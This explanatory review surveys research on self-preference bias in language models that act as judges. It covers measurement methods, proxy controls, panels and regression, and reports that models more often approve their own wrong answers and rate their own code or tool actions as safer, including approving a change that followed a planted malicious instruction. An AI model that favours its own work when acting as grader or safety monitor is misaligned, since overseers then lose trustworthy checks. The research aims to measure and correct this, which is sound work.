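# Self-preference in language models that judge, teach and select examples for themselves

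## What self-preference means and where it enters AI pipelines

Self-preference is the tendency of a large language model to favour its own output when it evaluates text. It matters because developers now use language models to grade answers written by language models, and the grading model has often written some of those answers itself. Researchers call the grading model a judge, whether it scores one answer or chooses between several.

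*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) gives an example in which a user asked for a list of blue items. OpenAI's GPT-4 said that as a language model it could not see the user's surroundings, listed ten things such as a blue shirt and a blue vase, and asked for more context. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo just listed ten blue things. A human rater preferred the plain list. GPT-4, comparing the two answers with no names attached, preferred its own. GPT-3.5-Turbo also preferred its own, and so agreed with the human. Only GPT-4 disagreed with the human, but counting how often each model picks its own answer would not show this difference.

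### How a model judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the formats that most later work uses. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, and names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives it a score. Either format can be reference-guided, meaning the prompt also contains a correct solution to check against. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) examines rubric-based judging, which splits the task into yes-or-no criteria, such as "no commas", and has the judge rule on each.

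Pairwise judges often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each question and showed them to judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in 23.8%. This is a hard test because the answers were nearly identical, but an experimenter who always put the judge's own answer first could easily mistake a position effect for self-preference.

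The remedy is to run each comparison twice with the order swapped, but researchers combine the two verdicts differently. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if an answer wins in both orders. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also counts a win if one order gives a win and the other a tie, and records a tie if the two orders give opposite winners. Wataoka and colleagues average the judge's scores across the two orders. The choice affects the result, because a rule that turns disagreements into ties discards close cases, where a judge's slight preference for its own answer might otherwise show.

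In the 2023 paper, Zheng and colleagues also compared the win rates that judges gave six models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, with the win rates that humans gave them. GPT-4 favoured itself with a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 with a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology but could not determine whether the models had it. The data were limited, the differences were small, and the judges also favoured some other models. A controlled test would have required rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is hard. The name "self-preference" took hold with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which used "self" only to mean that the same underlying model wrote and judged the text.

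### Four behaviours that share the name

Most papers use "self-preference" to mean that a model favours its own text when the prompt doesn't identify the writer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, then ranked all eight anonymous answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did, and all eight showed this preference.

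An anonymous answer can still carry traces of its author. The judge may be able to tell its own text from text by others, an ability that researchers call self-recognition. Or the text may simply be familiar to it, and the usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it can assign probabilities in the same way to text that it did not write. If it gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

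perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

- If every token has probability 0.5, perplexity is 1/0.5 = 2.
- If every token has probability 0.1, perplexity is 1/0.1 = 10.

A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it faced ten equally likely tokens at every step. Lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model, because the model built it from tokens to which it assigned high probability. Wataoka and colleagues found this pattern in every judge whose perplexities they could compute.

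Naming an author in the prompt can make a judge favour material that it would not favour unlabelled. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models. To remove differences in writing style, each model picked sets of 20 story elements from the same pool of 200 one-sentence descriptions. The models then scored sets labelled "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of the labels were false. Average scores on a seven-point scale were 0.29 to 0.57 points higher under the self-label, whoever had actually made the set. Without labels, the judges showed no preference for their own sets once the analysis adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges whose scores barely varied.

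Ansari and colleagues also printed the name of the model that wrote each answer beside it, and self-preference fell slightly, by 0.094 positions. A model's name may not identify an answer as the judge's own, perhaps because a judge does not always know what it is called. When Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, both said they were Claude 2.0.

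Leniency towards an action that the model has just taken is another distinct effect. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept the action fixed and changed only its place in the conversation. A model rated a piece of code or a tool command either in a fresh conversation, where the user presented it, or as a follow-up to its own earlier turn. Models tended to rate the same action as more correct or less risky when it appeared in their own turn. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve a code change that had followed a malicious instruction planted in the files. Self-attribution bias, as they call it, does not require a competing answer. It also depends little on an explicit statement that the model is the author, which is in tension with the label effect that Chae and colleagues found. The materials are very different, however, and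 a label may affect judgments of a story outline's originality more than judgments of a patch that passes or fails its tests.

Finally, a model can favour its own name or its maker. Lehr and colleagues gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two model names beside each. On its public website, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini 98% of the time. Through OpenAI's programming interface, with no opening instruction identifying the model, it did so 53% of the time, close to chance. This rose to 94% when a one-line instruction identified it as ChatGPT and fell to 0.2% when the line identified it as Gemini. The preference followed the identity the model was given. But the word task contains nothing the model wrote, so it is poor evidence of how the model would grade an essay.

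### Bias and benefit

A model that picks its own answer may be right to do so. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) compared models on reading-comprehension questions with known answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged itself the winner in 73% of its comparisons with other models. It overrated itself, but it did win most of them, 66%, according to the answer key. Weaker models in the study underrated themselves.

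Chen and colleagues found a sharper contrast on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, using pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B, a model from Alibaba, chose its own answer, it was right 96.57% of the time. Yet when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because a strong model is seldom wrong. For example, if a model is right in 960 of 1,000 such pairs and always chooses its own answer in those, and chooses its own answer in 34 of the 40 where it is wrong, then nearly 97% of its votes for itself are correct. But it catches only six of its 40 errors. Such a judge may be good enough for a developer building a leaderboard, but not for one who needs it to find the model's own mistakes.

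It therefore helps to keep three quantities apart:

- Raw self-preference is how often, or with what probability, a judge picks its own answer, with no correction for quality.
- Harmful self-preference is the probability that a judge picks its own answer when that answer is the worse one.
- Excess self-preference is harmful self-preference minus the rate at which the same judge picks equally bad answers by other models.

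To say that an answer is worse, an experimenter needs a reference label, which is a verdict they treat as correct. The label can come from an answer key, a test suite, people or a panel of unrelated models.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue for the last subtraction. A judge that got a question wrong probably finds it hard, and may be close to guessing when it grades other answers to the same question. It will then pick its own bad answer fairly often even if it doesn't favour itself. They therefore replace the judge's answer with a proxy, an answer from another model that is bad in the same way, and ask the judge again. If a judge picked its own wrong answers 40% of the time and the proxies 35% of the time, only five percentage points could be attributed to self-preference.

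The same distinction applies to learning. A model might improve more from examples it wrote itself than from a stronger model's examples, and this would not involve any judgement of their quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers train chat models, discusses one such benefit, which is that training a model on its own outputs makes it forget less of what it could already do. Finding that a model learns best from its own examples therefore does not show that it overrates them, and it may still learn well from examples it does overrate.

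### One model in several roles

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a development cycle in which the model acts at every stage: it gathers data, selects from it, learns, refines its answers and evaluates the result. For example, a company that wants a model to write better database code might use that same model wherever it can.

The company might begin with demonstrations, which are worked examples placed in the prompt to show the model how to do the task. They affect only the conversation that contains them and leave the model's parameters unchanged. The model can write its own demonstrations. In the MT-Bench work, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, acting as judge, a prompt containing three sample verdicts that GPT-4 had written. Its consistency when the order of the answers was swapped rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. They cautioned that a more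 consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

Next the model writes several thousand solutions and acts as a filter, keeping those it rates highly. The company then fine-tunes the model on them, which means it continues training the finished model on a smaller, chosen set of texts and so changes its parameters. Training data are on-policy if the model being trained produced them, and off-policy if they came from a person, another model or, strictly speaking, an earlier version of the same model. A biased filter at this stage could drop good solutions written in an unfamiliar way.

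The model then usually goes through preference training, where it learns from comparisons between better and worse responses, which also show it what to avoid. Either people or a judge can supply these comparisons. When the model's own grades decide which of its outputs it learns from, the procedure is called self-rewarding training. Pombal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which such a model becomes better at satisfying its own preferences without becoming better at the task. For database code, the company can instead run each query and reward the model when the result is correct, which Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This step uses no judge, so self-preference cannot distort the reward, though it may have shaped the data used in earlier steps.

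The company then needs to evaluate the new model, and the same model may serve as examiner. After release, it may also act as a monitor. Khullar and colleagues point out that coding agents already review their own changes, and that some assistants decide whether their own proposed actions are safe. When one model has been author, filter, student, examiner and monitor, an error it misses in one role is likely to get past it in the next, even if it doesn't particularly favor its own work.

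Using a different model as judge helps less if it is related to the model being judged. Preference leakage is a judge's favour towards models that learned from data produced by the judge or a close relative. Favour can also extend to other models of the same family, so *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies family preference separately, using a design in which no judge scores its own output. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from real requests to scientific AI agents, two of the three judges are also contestants. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while both other judges ranked Luna fourth.

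## Measuring it when answers can be checked

If a question has a known answer, an experimenter can check every vote that a judge casts for itself. Chen and colleagues did this with eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Each judge faced the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect answers. The judges and opponents all answer the same questions. Chen and colleagues used the 500 problems of MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and the short programming tasks of MBPP+.
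2. Label the answers. A script compares each final answer with the answer key, or runs each program against a test suite.
3. Have the judge compare. It sees the question, its own answer and one opponent's answer, with no names attached, and replies "A", "B" or "tie". It then sees the same pair in the opposite order.
4. Sort the pairs by who was right, and keep those in which exactly one answer is correct.

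The last step drops pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, because the answer key can't be used to rank them. A judge might reasonably prefer the clearer of two correct explanations, and detecting bias there takes other methods. Of the remaining pairs, only those in which the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right count towards harmful self-preference.

### Splitting the bias in two

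Let accuracy be the share of pairs that the judge's own answer wins. The judge's votes for itself come partly from pairs it lost and partly from pairs it won, so

raw self-preference = (1 − accuracy) × harmful self-preference + accuracy × rate of picking itself when right

An unbiased total would equal the accuracy, since the judge would claim as many wins as it had earned. Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the decomposition that Roytburg and colleagues use:

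bias = (1 − accuracy) × harmful self-preference − accuracy × (1 − rate of picking itself when right)

They call the first term unearned credit and the second unrecognized merit. Suppose a judge's answers win 70 of 100 pairs. The judge picks its own answer in 63 of the 70 pairs it won, a rate of 0.9, and in 15 of the 30 it lost, a rate of 0.5.

- Unearned credit is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.
- Unrecognized merit is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07.
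- The bias is 0.15 − 0.07 = 0.08.

A direct count agrees: the judge voted for itself 78 times and deserved 70.

The two terms can cancel. A judge that ignored the answers' content and picked its own answer 70% of the time at random would be useless, yet its bias would be 0.21 − 0.21 = 0. The gap of seven percentage points that Mahbub and Feng found for DeepSeek-V3 is also a net figure, so the share of comparisons in which the model wrongly picked its own answer over a better one could be much larger. Most later work therefore focuses on harmful self-preference alone.

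That rate still mixes favouritism with poor judging, so the experimenter also needs proxy answers. If the judge in the example picks equally wrong proxies at a rate of 0.45 in the 30 lost pairs, its excess self-preference is only 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05. In that case, 13.5 of the 15 votes that looked like favouritism would have gone to a wrong answer whoever wrote it.

### Strong models, right and wrong

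Chen and colleagues found that models that answered more questions correctly also picked their own answers more often. Across the eleven judges, the correlation was about 0.80 on MATH500, 0.82 on MMLU and 0.77 on MBPP+. When the stronger models picked their own answers, those answers were usually correct. In MMLU pairs with exactly one correct answer, 88.8% of Llama-3.3-70B's votes for itself went to the correct answer, compared with 33.3% of Llama-3.2-3B's.

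This describes the votes accurately, but it is weak evidence that strong models can tell good answers from bad. A judge that always voted for itself would be right as often as its answers were, so it would vote correctly more often as its answers improved, even if it never read the opponent's. The same problem affects another of their findings, that better generators are better judges, because every pair used to test it included the judge's own answer.

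A fairer test has models check answers that they didn't write. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) ran one with 21 chat and reasoning models on nine benchmarks. Each model read a problem and one solution, reasoned step by step, and judged the solution correct or incorrect. Models that were better at solving the problems were slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other model families, so some of the judging skill is real. But the better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions that came from themselves or from another model in their family.

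Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in pairwise comparisons. On MMLU, harmful self-preference was 30.1% for Llama-3.2-3B, 48.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 73.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. In the Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 53.7% for the 3B model to 73.5% for the 72B model, although the larger model's raw self-preference was only 52.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that more capable models are also more confident in their own responses, including wrong ones. The trend was weaker for code. On MBPP+, Llama-3.1-8B picked its own failing program 65.4% of the time, compared with 44.1% for the much stronger Llama-3.3-70B.

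The exact percentages depend on the opponent. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong on MMLU, it picked its own answer 20.7% of the time against GPT-4o and 100% of the time against Llama-3.2-1B. Its harmful self-preference of 86% on MATH500 is an unweighted average over seven opponents: 100% against five of them, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. A weak opponent seldom solves a problem that Qwen2.5-72B fails, so some of the 100% rates probably come from a few problems, yet each counts as much in the average as the rate against GPT-4o. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts and got 54.1%, from 20 cases.

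Some of the trend may come from poor judging rather than favouritism, since a strong model gets only the hard questions wrong. Neither Chen et al. nor Lu et al. compared a judge's own wrong answers with other models' wrong answers to the same questions.

### Putting another model's mistake in its place

For each question that the judge got wrong and the opponent got right, Roytburg and colleagues reran the comparison with proxies in place of the judge's own answer, keeping the opponent's answer the same. They averaged the probability that the judge gave to each vote over both orders of the answers and, for the proxies, over all the proxies for that question. They then subtracted the proxies' average from the probability for the judge's own answer to get one difference per question.

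They then tested whether the average difference was above zero by more than chance would explain. With N questions, the test statistic is

t = average difference ÷ √(variance of the differences ÷ N)

This is a paired test, so each question acts as its own control. A question that is hard for the judge raises both probabilities, and subtraction removes the shared part. The test is also one-sided, so it can detect a judge that favours its own mistakes but cannot distinguish one that is harsher on them from one with no preference.

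They used this control to repeat four earlier studies with 16 models and nine datasets, for a total of 37,448 comparisons. MATH500, MMLU, MBPP+ and the reading-comprehension test QuALITY have answer keys or test suites. The other five datasets cover general instructions, translation, truthfulness and news summaries, and their reference labels came from other AI models.

The control removed about 90% of measured harmful self-preference on average. Of 54 combinations of judge and dataset, 28 still showed a statistically significant excess, and 21 showed an excess of zero or below. If no judge favoured itself, a test at the usual 5% threshold would flag about three of the 54 by chance, so the surviving results are far too many to dismiss. The averages hide large differences between judges:

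| Judge and dataset | Harmful self-preference (%) | Excess (percentage points) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0 | 19.3 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 23.3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7 | −12.6 | 210 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH500 | 21.4 | −3.8 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MBPP+ | 25.8 | 10.3 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MBPP+ | 50.1 | −0.4 | 107 |
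| Llama-4-Scout, QuALITY | 35.3 | 6.5 | 2,146 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QuALITY | 33.5 | −7.6 | 2,341 |

On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time, 19.3 points more often than it picked equally wrong proxy answers from other models (about 43%). Llama-3.2-3B showed the opposite pattern, picking its own wrong answers 18.7% of the time and the proxies about 31% of the time.

The control also changes which judges look worst. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-3B has the highest rate of harmful self-preference, at 50.1%, but it performs close to chance on any failing program, and its excess is slightly negative. Qwen2.5-72B has one of the lowest uncorrected rates on this dataset but the highest excess.

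The finding that stronger models do worse when they are wrong holds on MMLU, where the excess in the Qwen2.5 family rises with every step in size: 2.8, 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 points. There is no such pattern on MATH500, where seven of the eleven judges had an excess below zero and only Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B had a significant positive one. Those two judges also had the fewest mistakes to examine, 24 and 20. A result that isn't significant doesn't prove a judge is fair either, since Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of 9.4 points on MATH500 and just missed significance with 29 cases.

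In the body of their paper, Roytburg and colleagues describe 89.6% as the average share of measured self-preference that evaluator uncertainty accounts for. In the conference abstract they link the figure to "total self-preference probability mass", and in their lay summary they say the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances. Their results table fits the first description best. For each judge and dataset, it lists the relative drop from harmful to excess self-preference, as in the worked example, where a fall from 0.50 to 0.05 is a drop of 90%. The plain average of these drops is 89.6% if one leaves out the four results on news summaries. This average gives a result from 20 cases the same weight as one from 2,000, and it includes drops of more than 100% wherever the excess is negative. It therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten instances of self-preference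 are false alarms. For Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, the drop was 68.9%.

The control shows that a judge would often have picked another model's wrong answer too, but the judge may have been guessing or may have confidently held the same misconception, so uncertainty is only one possible explanation. To support that explanation, Roytburg and colleagues measured the entropy of the judge's votes, which is highest, at 1 bit, for a 50–50 split and falls to about 0.47 bits at 90–10. Entropy when a judge assessed its own wrong answers closely tracked its entropy on the proxies, with a correlation of 0.85. But entropy doesn't show which answer the judge favored. A judge that chose its own wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the proxy's with probability 0.1 would have the same entropy in both cases, despite strongly preferring its own.

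### Whether the proxies match

The control is only as good as the match between the judge's answer and the proxy. Roytburg and colleagues matched answers that lost to the same opponent on the same question, but two wrong answers can still differ in how convincing they are.

This could produce the rise in excess with model size on MMLU even if no judge favoured itself. Suppose weak models tend to make obvious mistakes and strong models tend to make plausible ones. A weak judge's proxies would then usually look better than its own answers, lowering its excess, while a strong judge's proxies would usually look worse, raising its excess.

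Roytburg and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They compared each judge's overall win rate with the average win rate of the models that supplied its proxies. The two were similar, with a correlation of 0.85, which suggests that the proxies weren't systematically much stronger or weaker. Excluding proxies from the judge's own family, which might have benefited from family favouritism, also changed little. Finally, they tried two stricter matching rules on MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+ combined. One kept only proxies with the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that just the reasoning differed. The other kept only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table gives the excess in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

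| Judge | All proxies | Same wrong answer | Two closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (2.5) | 7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 11.8 (2.4) | 3.9 (3.9) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 13.5 (2.3) | 2.1 (3.2) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.2 (1.4) | −4.8 (2.1) | −6.1 (1.0) |

They conclude that their findings hold whichever rule they use. The direction of the larger effects does hold, but the size of the excess for strong judges depends a good deal on the rule. With proxies of similar ability, only Qwen2.5-72B still has an excess about twice its standard error. The estimates for Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B fall to within one standard error of zero, partly because using fewer proxies makes them noisier. Some of the excess in strong judges may therefore come from comparing them with weaker proxies. The negative result for Llama-3.2-3B holds under all three rules,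 so it is harder to attribute to how the proxies were matched.

The same-answer rule also helps with another problem. A page on the Effective Altruism Forum about the paper by Panickssery and colleagues describes a thought experiment in which one model answers a multiple-choice question and a second model marks the answer. The second model has to answer the question itself and compare. If it is a copy of the first, it will tend to reach the same answer and mark it correct, just as a person who took the same test twice would tend to give the same answers. This agreement doesn't require any self-preference.

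An ordinary proxy doesn't remove this effect, because it may be wrong in a way the judge would not be, but a proxy with the same wrong answer does, at least for the final answer. With the matched proxy, the three strong judges still preferred their own version by 7.9 to 13.5 points, so agreement about the final answer can't fully explain their preference. They may have found their own reasoning easier to agree with.

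In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers. When a model retried a question it had got wrong, without seeing its earlier answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time.

Their main experiment also accounts for differences in how convincing the answers are. Each of the six models judged every wrong answer from all six, with the author hidden, for a total of 122,364 judgments. A statistical model then estimated how lenient each judge was, how persuasive each author was, and how much acceptance changed when a model judged its own answers. All six accepted their own errors more readily, with odds of acceptance (the probability of accepting divided by the probability of rejecting) between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. A judge that accepted half of the other models'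 errors would accept about 70% of its own at the low end of that range and 90% at the high end.

These effects are much larger than most that Roytburg and colleagues found, but the comparison is only rough. Jin and colleagues had judges accept or reject one answer at a time, and they didn't require the other models to have made the same error as the judge. Their estimate therefore includes a judge's agreement with itself, and they say it doesn't identify the mechanism. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, judges also favoured their own correct answers. On average, the preference was 7.1 points stronger for their wrong answers, although no single model showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

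Although agreement and favouritism cause the same problem for a developer who needs to catch mistakes, they need different remedies. Hiding the author's identity might reduce favouritism, but it won't stop a model from repeating a mistake.

### Newer judges

Most of the judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested came out in 2024 or earlier, and the newest, Llama-4-Scout, dates from April 2025. Evidence on later models comes from experiments with different controls.

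Pombal and colleagues tested twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They turned each of 5,685 hidden unit tests into a yes-or-no criterion and asked the judge whether a program would pass it. For each judge, they divided the share of its own failures that it wrongly passed by the share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passed. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B had 5.97, and GPT-5 had 20.15. Qwen3-235B had 0.83, which was not clearly different from 1.

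A ratio can make a small difference look large. GPT-5's verdicts were correct 97% of the time, so it rarely passed another model's failing code, and a small denominator can produce a large ratio. A judge that passed 40% of its own failures and 2% of others' would have a ratio of 20, as would a judge that passed 10% and 0.5%. The excess would be 38 percentage points in the first case and 9.5 in the second. GPT-5's result also varied with the task. On IFEval, a test of simple instructions such as avoiding commas, its ratio was 1.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53.

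To test whether GPT-5's failures were simply harder to spot, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, so general difficulty doesn't explain it. For GPT-oss-120B, the ratio in the hardest group was only 1.13, indistinguishable from no preference, though it was higher in the easier groups. Grouping is a looser control than a proxy answer, because the programs in a group can fail different tests on different problems. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when it writes the code, it may misread it again when it judges, and grouping would not remove that effect.

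Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by models trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. An error in a newer model's answer has therefore often survived one check by the same model, so a second check by that model may not add much. Lu and colleagues' results fit this. They measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted solutions that were correct minus the share of all solutions that were correct. For Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, the gain was minimal when they checked themselves and largest when they checked other families. The older results may thus understate how often a current model approves its own mistakes, though they could still be right about how much of that approval is favouritism.

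Ansari and colleagues found self-preference in models as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol, but their medical questions had no answer key, so the votes can't be divided into earned and unearned. Using the proxy control on such models would require questions that they often get wrong. MATH500 yielded only 20 usable cases for Qwen2.5-72B, and it would yield fewer for a stronger model.

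## Measuring it when there is no answer key

A script can't check an essay, a translation or a piece of advice, so the experimenter needs some other estimate of how good each answer is. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, a different team from the Chen and colleagues of the answer-key experiments, write the problem as a sum. They treat a judge's score for an answer as the answer's true quality plus the judge's bias towards it. The probability that the judge picks its own answer over another is then

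P(own answer) = σ(δ + b)

Here δ is the quality of the judge's answer minus the quality of the other answer, b is the judge's bias, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When the answers are equally good and the judge has no bias, P is 0.5. The experimenter observes only P, and a high P can come from either a high δ or a high b.

The bias term can also include more than self-preference. A judge may favour its own answer because it wrote that answer, or because it prefers long answers and tends to write them. In the second case, it would favour an equally long answer by anyone. Either would distort a leaderboard, but only the first is self-preference in the strict sense. Methods differ in how they estimate δ and in how much of the judge's general taste they leave in b.

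### Human labels

The most direct substitute for an answer key is to ask people which answer is better, then subtract how often they pick the judge's answers from how often the judge picks its own. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, including English and Yoruba. Annotators chose A, B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason each time. They earned an average of $25 an hour and took about 12 minutes per pair, so the labels cost about $5 a pair, or $11,000 for the whole set, before the cost of reviewing them.

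Human labels are noisy, and Mikhailov and colleagues couldn't measure how often two annotators would have agreed, because only one person labelled each pair, with a later review. Annotators also often saw no difference, calling 72.4% of pairs a tie on truthfulness and 94.6% on safety. Judges called ties much less often, and it's not obvious how to count a judge's vote for itself when the annotator had no preference.

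Even perfect human labels would not correct for a judge's general preferences, such as a preference for longer answers. On average, the twelve judges in this benchmark chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, while people chose it in 60.2%. A judge that writes long answers could therefore choose its own answers more often than people do, even if authorship had no effect on its choices.

### A panel of unrelated models

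Chen, Wang and colleagues replaced the people with a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and tested judges from other families. For each pair of models, they subtracted the panel's win rate for the judge's answers from the win rate that the judge gave itself. They call the difference the DBG score:

DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

The correction can turn apparent self-preference into its opposite. On AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday user requests, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, but the panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated itself. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, preferred its own answers 53.8% of the time, while the panel preferred them 49.0% of the time, giving a DBG score of 4.8 percentage points. On translation from German, Llama-3.1-8B had a score of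 2.5 points when judging itself against Qwen2.5-7B.

The DBG score depends on the quality gap δ as well as the bias b, because the same bias changes the judge's choices more often when the answers are close in quality. If b is 0.5 and the answers are equally good, the judge picks its own answer 62% of the time instead of 50%, a score of 12 points. If its own answer is much better (δ = 3), the rate rises only from 95.3% to 97.1%, a score of under 2 points. Scores measured against different opponents are therefore hard to compare.

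Poor judging causes a larger problem. Suppose a very weak model wins 5% of its comparisons according to the panel, and judges by guessing. It will pick itself half the time and get a DBG score of 45 points without favouring itself. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models show less self-preference and suggest that better judging may be the reason. But scores would fall in much the same way if larger models just guessed less, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that some larger models favour their own wrong answers on MMLU more than smaller models do.

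The panel also makes mistakes. To check it, Chen, Wang and colleagues had people compare answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B to 100 requests. The panel gave the larger model 66% of the wins and people gave it 63%, but the panel and the people agreed on only 74 requests. Independent choices with those win rates would agree on about 54. The similar win rates are reassuring for averages over many questions, but many DBG scores are only a few points, about the size of the gap between the panel and people.

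Adding more models to the panel doesn't necessarily cancel their errors. In the PRIMEAPE data, Mikhailov and colleagues found that the five best judges agreed with each other more than with people. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict, which differed from the human label. If the tested judge shares a preference with the panel that people don't have, the subtraction hides it. The panel should also exclude models from the tested judge's family. When Pombal and colleagues removed each judge's family from their five-model panel for medical answers, GPT-5's self-preference ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and that of GPT-oss-120B, which had been on the panel, rose from 1.00 to about 1.3.

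### Separating quality from favour by regression

A win rate throws away the size of the difference between two answers. If judges give scores instead, a regression can estimate how much of a judge's score quality explains and how much is left over for its own work. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Play Favorites*. In outline, the model is

judge's score = strictness + slope × human score + bonus × (1 if the judge wrote the answer, otherwise 0) + error

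The strictness term accounts for a judge that scores everyone high, and the slope accounts for one that uses a narrower range than people do. If, among answers that people scored 4, a judge gives an average of 4.2 to other models' answers and 4.5 to its own, the bonus is 0.3 points. Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested nine judges on more than 5,000 expert-rated answers and found a positive bonus for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also favoured other models from their own families.

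The regression needs human scores, so it doesn't reduce the labelling required. It corrects for the judge's strictness and scale, but the bonus still includes the judge's tendency to score its own writing style higher, as well as any real merit that the human raters missed.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation without human ratings of the answers. Twelve models that accept images each wrote captions for 4,500 pictures, and all twelve then scored every caption. The average scores form a table with a column for each judge and a row for each caption writer. Koyama and colleagues standardised each column, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, to remove differences in the judges' strictness. They then standardised each row to remove differences in how good the writers were. After both steps, the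 entry where a judge's column meets its own row shows how far its scores for its own captions differ from the other judges' scores for them.

All twelve models had a positive score for themselves. If the signs were independent coin flips, this would happen about once in 4,000 tries. The highest score was 3.02, for InternVL2.5-8B. No value in a standardised row of twelve can exceed about 3.3, so InternVL was nearly as much of an outlier as the scale permits, but the score doesn't measure how many points it added to its own captions. The experiment required 1.3 million scores, and it defines quality as the average score the twelve judges give an author, so a taste they all share counts as quality.

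### Control judges

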